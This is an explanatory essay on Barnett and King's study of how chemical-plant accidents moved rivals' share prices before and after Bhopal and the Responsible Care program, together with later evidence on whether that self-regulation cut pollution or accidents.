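# Barnett and King's "Good Fences Make Good Neighbors": shared reputation and self-regulation in the chemical industry

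## Bhopal and the shared reputation of chemical firms

Outsiders often judge companies in the same industry together, so one company's accident can cost its rivals money. Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested this idea on the American chemical industry. They measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Rivals in the same line of business lost value on average. The losses grew after the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, and became negligible after 1989, when the industry's American trade association adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Barnett and King concluded that the firms shared a reputation worth protecting, and that industry self-regulation (rules that firms write for themselves and follow voluntarily)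 had helped to protect it.

### The leak and its effect on other firms

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank at a plant in Bhopal. Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. More than 500,000 people were in the path of the gas. The leak was the deadliest industrial accident on record, though the number of deaths is still disputed. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259, Barnett and King give a range of 3,000 to 10,000, and some claims exceed 16,000.

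Several safety systems were out of action that night. Operators had shut down the refrigeration for the tanks, maintenance workers had removed a pipe leading to the tower that burned off escaping gas, and the device for neutralizing the gas was on standby. Barnett and King write of "errors" where others would write of accidents because a leak that nobody intended can still show that managers chose to spend too little on safety. Outsiders may then suspect that the managers of similar plants have made the same choice.

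Insurers, who had already become more cautious about the industry, reacted within weeks. In February 1985 a broker told the trade magazine *Chemical Week* that Bhopal had given them "an excuse to say no", even to chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public. Warren Anderson, the chairman of Union Carbide, said: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Anderson had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but executives at competing companies, who had good reason to keep their distance, came to much the same view. Dave Buzzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, later recalled learning that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer when another company had an accident.

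Public opinion of the chemical industry also worsened. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite trade association figures showing that favorable opinion fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Because the figures compare only two years a decade apart, they don't show how much of the change was due to Bhopal. The industry was already in trouble before 1984, partly because of an explosion at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, and the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State.

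A survey by Dow's Canadian company gives more direct evidence on whether firms shared a reputation. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) recount in *Responsible Care* that Dow Canada measured public opinion in the early 1980s by distance from its plants. People within six kilometres viewed Dow differently from the industry. Beyond six kilometres, their image of Dow followed their image of the industry, and the good conduct of Dow's plants made practically no difference. The timing suggests that Bhopal worsened a problem that chemical firms already had.

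### What makes a reputation a commons

In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett named this problem a "reputation commons." A commons is a resource that many parties share and none controls, such as a pasture open to every herdsman in a village. A reputation commons arises when one firm's conduct changes how observers judge another firm or the industry as a whole. Bad behavior by some firms does not create a commons if observers can judge each firm independently of its rivals.

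A company can therefore be inside the commons for one audience and outside it for another, as Dow was on either side of the six-kilometre line. It also follows that a firm able to set itself apart has no commons problem. Yue and Ingram make this point in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, but add that few firms manage it. Nike and Starbucks faced protests over labor conditions that Yue and Ingram describe as better than those of their peers.

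Chemical firms find it especially hard to stand out. Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that they mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about the risks of their products and seldom notices the benefits. Drug companies also make chemicals, and a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines. Yet the public thinks much better of drug companies, which Nash explains by the fact that patients experience the benefits firsthand. This is a hypothesis about why some industries acquire a single public identity. Nash notes that the difference in public opinion might also arise because people choose to take a medicine but seldom choose to live with a factory's byproducts.

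The usual economic explanation for why people judge one firm by another's conduct comes from Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993). Observers see individual conduct only imperfectly, so they use the group's past to fill in what they do not know about the individual. They would have no use for the group's record if they saw individual conduct perfectly. If they saw none of it, good conduct would earn a member nothing, so no member would have a reason to behave well.

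In Tirole's model, a buyer must decide how far to trust a supplier. The buyer can offer a valuable task, which yields H if the supplier is honest and D if the supplier cheats, or a safer task, which yields h or d, with H > h > d > D. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they gain by it. The buyer may or may not find out that a supplier has cheated before. Suppose a brief temptation leads the opportunists to cheat once. Because buyers may discover this, the opportunists have less to gain from honesty and keep cheating. Buyers grow suspicious of everyone, including newcomers, whom they cannot tell apart from the old offenders. Newcomers then gain too little from honesty, and they cheat too. If the group replaces its members slowly enough, the bad reputation lasts after the people who caused it have left, and a single period of good behavior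 does not repair it.

Tirole was thinking of officials in a country and workers in a firm. Barnett and King apply his argument one level up, with firms as the members and the industry as the group. They extend it by analogy rather than by derivation, but the analogy suits an industry whose tanks and reactors few outsiders can inspect.

Penalties that fall on a whole industry also tie firms together. Barnett and King's main example is Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The government could not establish which companies had contributed to the dumps, so it charged a fee to all chemical producers. Ignorance about individual firms was again part of the cause. Their other example is American water pollution rules, which often set one standard for each industry because a common policy is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption. A regulator could write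 such a rule even while knowing exactly which plants were dirty. Better information about individual firms would therefore weaken a commons that rests on ignorance, but it might not affect one that rests on administrative convenience.

### Why cooperation looked unlikely

Hardin (1968) gave the classic account of a commons in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, using the example of herdsmen sharing a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals, and together they destroy the pasture. Hardin later used ocean fishing as an example and specified, in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin.

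Safety spending in a chemical plant has a similar structure. Suppose a measure costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by p. An accident would cost the firm L and other firms S. The industry gains from the measure if c is less than p(L + S), but the firm gains only if c is less than pL. When c is between pL and p(L + S), the firm skips the measure, and other firms carry part of the risk.

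The comparison to a fishery has limits, though. Catching fish depletes the stock, whereas firms can benefit from a good reputation without depleting it, and the damage comes from accidents and misconduct. Yue and Ingram also point out that a fish stock recovers only if people catch fewer fish, while a reputation can recover without any change in conduct because it consists of perceptions. A program that restores an industry's reputation may therefore not have made its plants any safer.

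However the firms chose to repair their reputation, someone had to pay for it. A better reputation would benefit every chemical company, including free riders that had contributed nothing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested individuals will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or something forces them to. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, this became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

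King and Lenox describe two ways a voluntary code could fail on this reasoning. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and any member may adopt the code on paper without doing the work. Antitrust law makes both harder to prevent because it limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. Under Olson's theory, a code may still work in an industry with a few very large firms. A company the size of Du Pont bears so much of the cost of the industry's bad reputation that it may gain from paying for improvement even if smaller firms free ride.

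Ostrom was more hopeful because case studies showed that the users of some fisheries, forests and aquifers had kept them from ruin without a government imposing rules or dividing the resource into private property. They succeeded where they could negotiate common rules, see who was breaking them, and enforce them. A sudden crisis often prompted them to act. Maine's lobster fishers, for example, began to regulate themselves after the fishery's collapse closed important canneries.

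Yue and Ingram show that businesses with a shared reputation can meet similar conditions. Before the United States had a central bank, a few bank failures in New York could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money from sound banks too. The New York Clearing House Association had 50 to 60 member banks in the years when it regulated the market. It required weekly reports on their condition, could audit their books at any time, and suspended or expelled banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Membership lowered a bank's risk of failure by an estimated 56%, after correcting for the possibility that the banks that joined already differed from the rest.

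### Responsible Care in the 1990s

The chemical industry's own attempt at self-regulation began in Canada in 1979, when the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a nonbinding, one-page statement of good intentions. About a dozen members signed it in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold the company to the statement after an accident. In 1984, after Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust, the association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. The working program, Responsible Care, is usually dated to 1985. According to Moffet and colleagues, the association hoped voluntary action would prevent the kind of restrictive regulation its members saw spreading in the United States.

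The American Chemistry Council (ACC), the US trade association then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its version in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Its roughly 180 member firms accounted for most of the industry's output. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship, meaning a company's responsibility for its products after they leave the plant.

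Community outreach came first. Companies had to work with local officials and gave thousands of plant tours, while the ACC spent millions of dollars on advertising to humanize the industry. Nash summarizes 1995 interviews at 16 mid-sized companies, in which many employees said that dealing with the community was the whole purpose of Responsible Care.

The ACC supervised its members lightly. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the ACC the results, signed by its chief executive. At first there was no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any single company was doing. From 1994 a company could have a team of industry managers and outsiders review its management systems, but the ACC did not require this. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow companies to one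 of its committees, whose members and staff urged those companies to do more. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. The ACC could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code, but it said it had never expelled one.

Canada's program was stricter in some respects. Outside experts and environmental and labor advocates reviewed six or seven drafts of its codes, external verification began in 1994, and the association asked one company to leave for neglecting public outreach.

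The American codes also specified which functions companies should perform and which specialists they should employ, but set no level of pollution or safety for a plant to reach. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox observe that a company could have met this requirement by redesigning its production process, phasing out a solvent, or using less paper in its offices.

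## How one firm's accident moved its rivals' share prices

Responsible Care could repair the industry's shared reputation only if outsiders came to judge the industry differently. Barnett and King looked for that change in the stock market. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If an explosion at one plant leads investors to expect stricter rules or weaker demand across the chemical industry, other chemical firms' shares should fall too. Barnett and King measured this spillover before Bhopal, between Bhopal and the end of 1989, and from 1990 to 2000.

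### The accidents, the firms and the measure

Barnett and King searched newspapers and newswires for terms such as "gas leak" and "explosion" and found 359 possible accidents. They excluded many as irrelevant, such as ammonia spills on restaurant floors. They also excluded transport accidents, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because it was unclear whether outsiders would blame the carrier, the producer or the seller. They dropped others because press reports were incomplete, which left 123. They then reduced the sample to 92 by dropping 15 accidents in which nobody was hurt, 15 that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal itself, because it was so extreme.

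The study excludes Bhopal from its sample and measures how investors reacted to much smaller accidents before and after it. In *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995) examined the direct effect of Bhopal and found that other chemical producers lost a statistically significant but economically small amount, which later gains completely offset.

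The sample of firms included 735 listed companies with any chemical operations, even if chemicals were a sideline. Pairing each accident with the other firms gave 30,751 observations, or about 334 per accident. For each pair, Barnett and King calculated a daily abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the return on the firm's shares that day and M is the return on the whole market. Barnett and King estimated a and b from the 254 trading days before the accident, so b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a is 0, b is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%. The share should rise by 1.2%, and if it rises by only 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns through the fifth day after the accident. The actual calculation used logarithms of returns, to allow for compounding. A shorter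 window might end before investors knew how bad an accident was, and a longer one would include more unrelated news.

As a check, Barnett and King applied the same measure to the firms that had the accidents, which lost 1.01% on average. *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) found a similar average loss of 1.3% over two days for 64 explosions worldwide.

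### Losses before and after Bhopal

Barnett and King tested five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An accident at one firm harms other firms in its industry | Supported |
| A major crisis increases this harm | Supported |
| A self-regulation program created after the crisis reduces it | Supported |
| The program reduces the harm that members' accidents do to other firms | Supported |
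| The program reduces the harm that members suffer from other firms' accidents | Not supported |

The simplest model that distinguishes the three periods predicts a firm's five-day abnormal return, in percent. It starts from 0.34 and makes these adjustments:

- −0.87 if the firm has a plant in the same line of business as the accident
- −0.59 if an employee died
- −0.34 × ln(1 + number of employees injured)
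- +0.75 if the accident happened before Bhopal, or +1.02 if it happened after 1989

"Same line of business" means the same four-digit government industry code, a fine enough division to separate paint from fertilizer.

For an accident that injures 3.5 employees, the average, and kills none, the injury term is 0.34 × ln(4.5), or about 0.51. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, a rival in the same line of business would lose about 1.0% (0.34 − 0.87 − 0.51 = −1.04), though Barnett and King give about 1.1%. The loss would be 0.3% before Bhopal and roughly zero after 1989. Barnett and King do not report a figure for chemical firms in other lines of business, but the same coefficients give one.

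| Period | Firm in the same line of business | Chemical firm in another line |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | −0.29% | +0.58% |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | −1.04% | −0.17% |
| 1990 to 2000 | −0.02% | +0.85% |

These effects are small compared with the ordinary movement of share prices. The five-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, and the models explained only 1% to 2% of the variation. Barnett and King reply that most news about a company has nothing to do with accidents elsewhere, and that such news does not bias the estimates unless it coincides with the accidents. They take no position on whether losses of this size led firms to create Responsible Care, but they think fear of another large accident was part of the reason.

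### "Walling in" accidents

A code of conduct might protect the whole industry by making an accident at a member firm less alarming. Or membership might mark a firm as safer, so that investors would not sell its shares when another firm had an accident. To test which was true, Barnett and King added terms for whether the firm that had the accident was an ACC member and whether the affected firm was one.

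Before the program, an accident at an ACC member did 0.81 points more harm to other firms than an accident at a non-member. The program lowered this difference by 1.08 points, so from 1990 members' accidents did slightly less harm than non-members'. When the model separated members' accidents from non-members', the general improvement after 1989 shrank from 0.92 points to 0.27 and was no longer statistically significant, so the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member firms.

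The affected firms did not measurably benefit from being members themselves. The estimated effect of their membership was −0.53 points, which would mean slightly larger losses, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Separating accidents at fellow members from accidents at non-members did not change this conclusion.

The study's title comes from Robert Frost's poem *Mending Wall*, whose speaker rebuilds a stone wall with his neighbor and wonders what they are "walling in or walling out". In Barnett and King's study, the wall is the chemical industry's self-regulation program, which its members paid for. The program limited the effect of a member's accidents on its rivals' share prices, including those of rivals that had not joined, but did not protect the member's own share price from other firms' accidents.

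That makes it harder to explain why firms joined at all. One clue is that, in a statistical correction for self-selection, firms whose unmeasured traits made them likely to join also tended to lose more from other firms' accidents, so they may have had more to gain from a calmer market. Large chemical companies could also press their smaller suppliers to join. Barnett and King note that the evidence of this is a few anecdotes, and they leave the question open.

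Barnett and King infer that outreach weakened the effect of one firm's accident on its rivals' share prices. People learn from an accident only if it reveals something they did not already expect. Barnett and King cite the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train wreck with many deaths may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small incident at a nuclear waste repository may cause a great deal because people take it as a warning of worse to come. Plant tours and meetings with local officials might have made chemical plants more familiar, so that an accident at one caused less alarm about the others. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." The ACC had also upgraded its emergency center, which put rescuers in touch with experts on the chemicals involved, so reassuring information could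 reach the public faster.

But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, or whether investors noticed. They reached their explanation partly by elimination, since earlier studies had not found that members cut pollution faster than non-members. The timing is also awkward for this explanation, though they do not treat it as a problem. They say parts of the program began soon after Bhopal, yet they found the largest spillovers in the years just after it. Outreach might have needed time to work, or started on too small a scale. Without a measure of outreach, the share prices cannot show whether it reduced the spillovers.

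A companion study suggests that Responsible Care also had a benefit specific to its members. *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007) examined the volatility of chemical shares, or how widely their prices swung up and down. Volatility rose across the industry after Bhopal. After Responsible Care began, it fell for members but not for non-members.

The two results can both be true. The 2008 study concerns whether share prices rose or fell in the days after particular accidents, whereas volatility reflects every kind of news. Investors may have come to see members as generally steadier companies but still marked down their shares when another firm had an accident. If so, members gained something that free riders did not, which would help explain why firms joined. But the firms that joined may also have been becoming steadier for other reasons.

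### How much rests on a few accidents

Several doubts about the 2008 results come from a closer look at the published figures. Barnett and King do not discuss them.

Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal. If each accident contributed a similar number of observations, the sample includes about four accidents from before Bhopal, perhaps 15 from between Bhopal and Responsible Care, and 73 from afterwards. The conclusion that Bhopal made spillovers worse therefore depends on comparing about four accidents with about 15. The mechanism test has the same weakness, because the published averages imply that accidents at non-members before 1990 also supplied only about 4% of the observations. The finding that members' accidents used to do more harm depends on those few accidents.

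The 30,751 observations also overstate the amount of evidence. Shares in the same industry tend to move together, even after allowing for the market. If news about oil prices or interest rates moves hundreds of chemical shares in the week after an accident, the data count that one event hundreds of times. Kolari and Pynnönen show in *Event-Study Methodology* that when n firms share an event date and their abnormal returns have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average return is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. With 100 firms and a correlation of just 0.05, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one more than 40% of the time.

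Barnett and King mention only one correction to their standard errors, White's method, which allows some observations to be noisier than others but does not allow for firms' share prices moving together after the same accident. A rough check also suggests that they treated the observations as independent. With about 24,300 observations after 1989 and 5,200 between Bhopal and Responsible Care, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 9.8 × √(1/24,300 + 1/5,200), or 0.15, if every observation were independent, which matches the published figure. The same calculation for the period before Bhopal gives 0.31, and the published figure is 0.32.

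The size of this effect depends on the correlation. Kolari and Pynnönen cite an average correlation of 0.04 between firms' daily returns within American industries. With 334 firms per accident, that would make the true standard errors about 3.8 times as large. An estimate normally must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. The table compares the published estimates with this threshold under two assumed correlations.

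| Estimate | Published ratio to standard error | Ratio if correlation is 0.01 | Ratio if correlation is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (+0.75) | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| After 1989 (+1.02) | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Program's effect on harm from members' accidents (+1.08) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

These figures are approximate, and only a reanalysis of the data could give the correct ones. But with a correlation of just 0.01, only one of the three results, the improvement after 1989, would still be significant. The gap between firms in the same line of business and other chemical firms is more reliable, because it compares firms after the same accident, so news that moves the whole industry largely cancels out. The gap narrows from 0.87 points to about 0.6 when the model controls for differences between industries or between firms, but it remains significant.

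It is still unclear what the improvement after 1989 consisted of. The model used for the worked example applies the same period terms to every chemical firm, whatever its line of business, so the gap between close rivals and the rest is fixed at 0.87 points in all three periods. A more direct test would measure whether that gap widened after Bhopal and narrowed after 1989, but none of the published models includes one.

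The result for firms in other lines of business is also hard to explain. After 1989, they gained about 0.85% in the days following an average accident. Less fear of spillovers could bring a loss back to zero, but it wouldn't lead investors to bid up a paint company's shares after a fertilizer plant exploded. Something else was probably raising chemical firms' abnormal returns in those years, and it would have raised close rivals' returns too.

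### Other explanations and the replies

New laws may be part of what else changed. According to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*, concerns triggered by Bhopal led Congress to pass a right-to-know act in 1986. The act required plants to notify officials of accidental releases and report their toxic emissions every year. In November 1990, Congress ordered a federal standard for preventing chemical accidents. The resulting rule, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), required employers to analyze the hazards of their processes, train workers and investigate accidents.

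These laws could produce the same pattern as Responsible Care. While Congress and regulators were still deciding what to do, each accident might have made strict rules more likely for every firm. Once the rules were in place, another accident had less effect on regulation. The right-to-know act also gave the public some of the information that the industry's outreach was meant to provide. But a law that covers every plant does not easily explain why the harm to rivals shrank mainly for accidents at ACC members. The mechanism test is therefore the best reply to this objection, although there were few early accidents at non-members.

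Barnett and King's results stayed much the same when they allowed for fixed differences between firms and when they corrected for self-selection. They also allowed for anything that affected all chemical firms in a given year, such as a recession or a new law, and the reduction in harm from members' accidents grew to 1.43 points. This last check cannot support the comparison between periods, because adding the year terms to the model requires removing the period terms.

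Barnett and King also tested whether people had forgotten about Bhopal. They added the number of days since the leak, both as a plain count and as a logarithm, and neither had a significant effect. The logarithm did weaken the estimate for the period before Bhopal in some models, because the two overlap heavily. The results also held after they allowed for how recent and how severe the previous accident had been, in case the frequency of bad news was affecting investors.

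The basic method is sound for this kind of question. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that abnormal returns can be badly misleading over long periods, in volatile markets, or when events tend to coincide with particular market conditions. They remain reliable over short windows when the timing of events is random, as it is for explosions. But random timing helps because errors average out over many events, and the four accidents before Bhopal are too few for much averaging.

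### Rivals that gain from an accident

An accident can also help a firm's competitors, because if a plant shuts down, its customers may buy from them instead. Brown, Corbet and colleagues, in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*, call this the "switch" effect and contrast it with contagion, the fear that the whole industry will face higher costs or lose public trust. A measured spillover is the net result of the two. A spillover of zero might mean that investors ignored the accident, or that they expected new orders to offset the cost of new regulation. The smaller losses after 1989 could therefore reflect less contagion, more switching, or both.

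Brown and colleagues studied 60 American accidents between 2000 and 2013 and found that whether close competitors' shares rose or fell depended on how many people were killed or injured. When there were fewer than ten casualties, competitors' shares were up 0.12% after five days and 0.82% after 30. When there were 10 to 99, they were down 1.45% after five days. They fell 2.25% over five days and 5.05% over 30 after the two accidents with at least 100 casualties. Only ten accidents had 10 to 99 casualties, and the statistical tests do not correct for the tendency of competitors' shares to move together, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

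The broad pattern agrees with the 2008 study, however. Barnett and King call the spillover after 1989 negligible, but that applies to an average accident with no deaths. For an accident that kills an employee and injures 20, their model gives close rivals a loss of about 1.1%, even with Responsible Care in place.

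## Whether Responsible Care made plants cleaner or safer

Steadier share prices benefit chemical companies' shareholders, but they don't by themselves help the people who work in a plant or live near one. People who say self-regulation works may mean that it reduces harm to the public, reduces the harm one firm does to its rivals, or keeps the government from imposing stricter rules, and a program can do one of these without the others.

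Responsible Care does not seem to have prevented new government regulation. Government rules covered 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, according to figures cited by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Without the program, there might have been even more regulation, or less if legislators found it easier to require what large firms already did. The evidence on harm to the public is more direct, but records of toxic emissions and records of serious accidents support different conclusions.

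### Pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal record of factories' toxic emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

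The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than predicted, and they tended to be in dirtier lines of business. King and Lenox had expected firms with poor records to join because they had the most to gain from the cover of membership. They concede that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Members' scores also improved by 0.045 less per year than those of non-members, a small gap given that yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which remove every lasting difference between firms. In the firm-level data, the estimate grew to 0.070, but its standard error nearly tripled because the estimate now relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. In the plant-level data, the estimate shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. These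 results don't settle whether members improved more slowly than other firms, but they provide no evidence that members improved faster.

Another of King and Lenox's comparisons was more robust. After 1989, the yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members, and this gap remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. Members still improved, though more slowly, as the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

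Self-selection can bias all such comparisons. The program will look worse than it was if firms joined for help or cover because they found pollution hard to cut, and better if the firms that joined would have cleaned up anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this with instruments, which are variables that affect whether a firm joins but have no other connection to pollution at the plant in question.

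In their example, Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway, and membership would also apply the program to its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from the program. This method works only for firms with several plants. For the full sample, they used whether a firm had belonged to the ACC before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was among other plants in the same line of business.

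Their final estimates, from 2013, cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

The exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that the program failed to cut pollution. An earlier draft, which measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants, estimated an increase of 3% to 5%. That estimate was indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The instruments are also open to question. Pressure in New Jersey might lead Dow to develop cleaner equipment and install it in Louisiana too, although that error would make the program look better than it was. Long-standing ACC members might also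 have differed from newcomers in ways that affected their later pollution.

### Accidents

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable result on safety. At 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, they counted 304 workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but they also tended to be larger and in more polluting lines of business.

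To correct for self-selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a federal rule on hazardous air pollutants. Firms that released a large share of these pollutants had to cut them whether or not they joined Responsible Care, so the program's pollution code added little to their costs, and the good publicity gave them a reason to join. The rule should have had little direct effect on accidents, because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes does not prevent falls or pressure buildup in reactors.

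By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. It implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants if they had stayed out of the program, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. The corresponding figure for accidents that involved chemical processes or violations related to the program's codes is 6.70, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of all accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated the two figures separately, using a method that doesn't guarantee they will be consistent, but the contradiction shows how imprecise they are.

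A simpler method, matching, compares member plants with non-member plants that have similar recorded characteristics. It gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the other estimate. Given members' actual rate of 1.59, that would be a drop of roughly 30%. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how seriously managers already took safety. If more careful firms were more likely to join, even this smaller estimate is too high.

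The benefit may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found that membership had no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that the program helped only in its early years, or that other chemical firms later caught up.

### Why a program might improve safety but not pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and benefits of each improvement to the firm. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs. Managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and it may not be profitable because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the inventory.

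Responsible Care was better suited to getting managers' attention than to making them spend money. Chief executives faced pressure from their peers at regional meetings, and plants had to audit their own safety. Managers may overlook a precaution even when it would save the firm money. A reminder can help in that case, but it does much less when the precaution costs more than it saves.

The difference might also come partly from how the data are recorded. Companies report their own emissions, often from estimates, whereas a death or a hospital stay is harder to miss. If Responsible Care led members to count their emissions more thoroughly, their recorded pollution could rise even if their actual pollution did not.

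Barnett and King's case that outreach calmed investors rested partly on the pollution studies. The accident results weaken that case, because investors who worry about explosions should care more about safety than about routine emissions. If member plants had become safer, investors had a reason to treat an accident at one of them as bad luck rather than as evidence of careless management across the industry. Outreach could still have contributed, but pollution data alone cannot rule out that investors were responding to better safety.

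Barnett and King also measured the harm each accident did to rivals, not the number of accidents, so a fall in the number would be an additional benefit. If a program reduced accidents by 30% and halved the harm from each one, the total harm to rivals would fall by 65%.

### Why firms joined

Rivals' share prices benefited whether or not the rivals were members, so each firm had a reason to let others pay for the program. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data from the chemical industry to test two explanations for why firms joined anyway: they wanted a benefit reserved for members, or they wanted to sustain a program that helped the whole industry. The evidence favored the second explanation.

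*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) argues that some firms stay in the program out of self-interest, because they would lose more from its collapse than they pay to belong. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and its program needs six members to be credible. Membership costs each firm $3 million a year, and if the program collapses, new regulation will cost each firm $5 million a year. When there are exactly six members, a firm that leaves saves $3 million but loses $5 million, so all six stay. The other four benefit without paying. According to Lenox, the free riders in the chemical industry tended to be small firms or firms with little chemical production, whose absence was unlikely to bother outsiders.

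The argument explains why firms would join Responsible Care, but not why they would carry out its practices. Outsiders can check a membership list much more easily than what happens inside a plant. In theory, a core group of firms might cut pollution to keep the program credible while other members did little. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group and found that the program had significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1% of participating plants.

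### Checks by outside auditors

The program's critics had never been satisfied with members' own reports. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign group, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the program required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

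In 2002, the ACC approved third-party certification, in which an outside auditor checks that a company follows the code. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. Andrew King later said in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect. However, the environmental evidence he cites comes from an article published in 2005, too early to show what mandatory certification achieved.

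Two later studies compared changes at member plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same period. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years, although their preliminary 2013 draft had reported a decline.

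The accident study could easily have missed a real improvement, because serious accidents are rare. In the 2014 version, which used a larger sample, member plants had 32 accidents in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after it began. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.09 accidents a year per 100 plants, but the published standard error implies a 95% range from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members averaged 0.81 accidents on the same scale, so certification might have halved their accidents without the effect being statistically significant.

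There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Auditors verify that a company has a system for setting goals and tracking progress, but the standard, like the original codes, does not limit how much a plant may pollute. On safety, Li and colleagues suggest that audits added no pressure because firms already had good reasons to follow the requirements.

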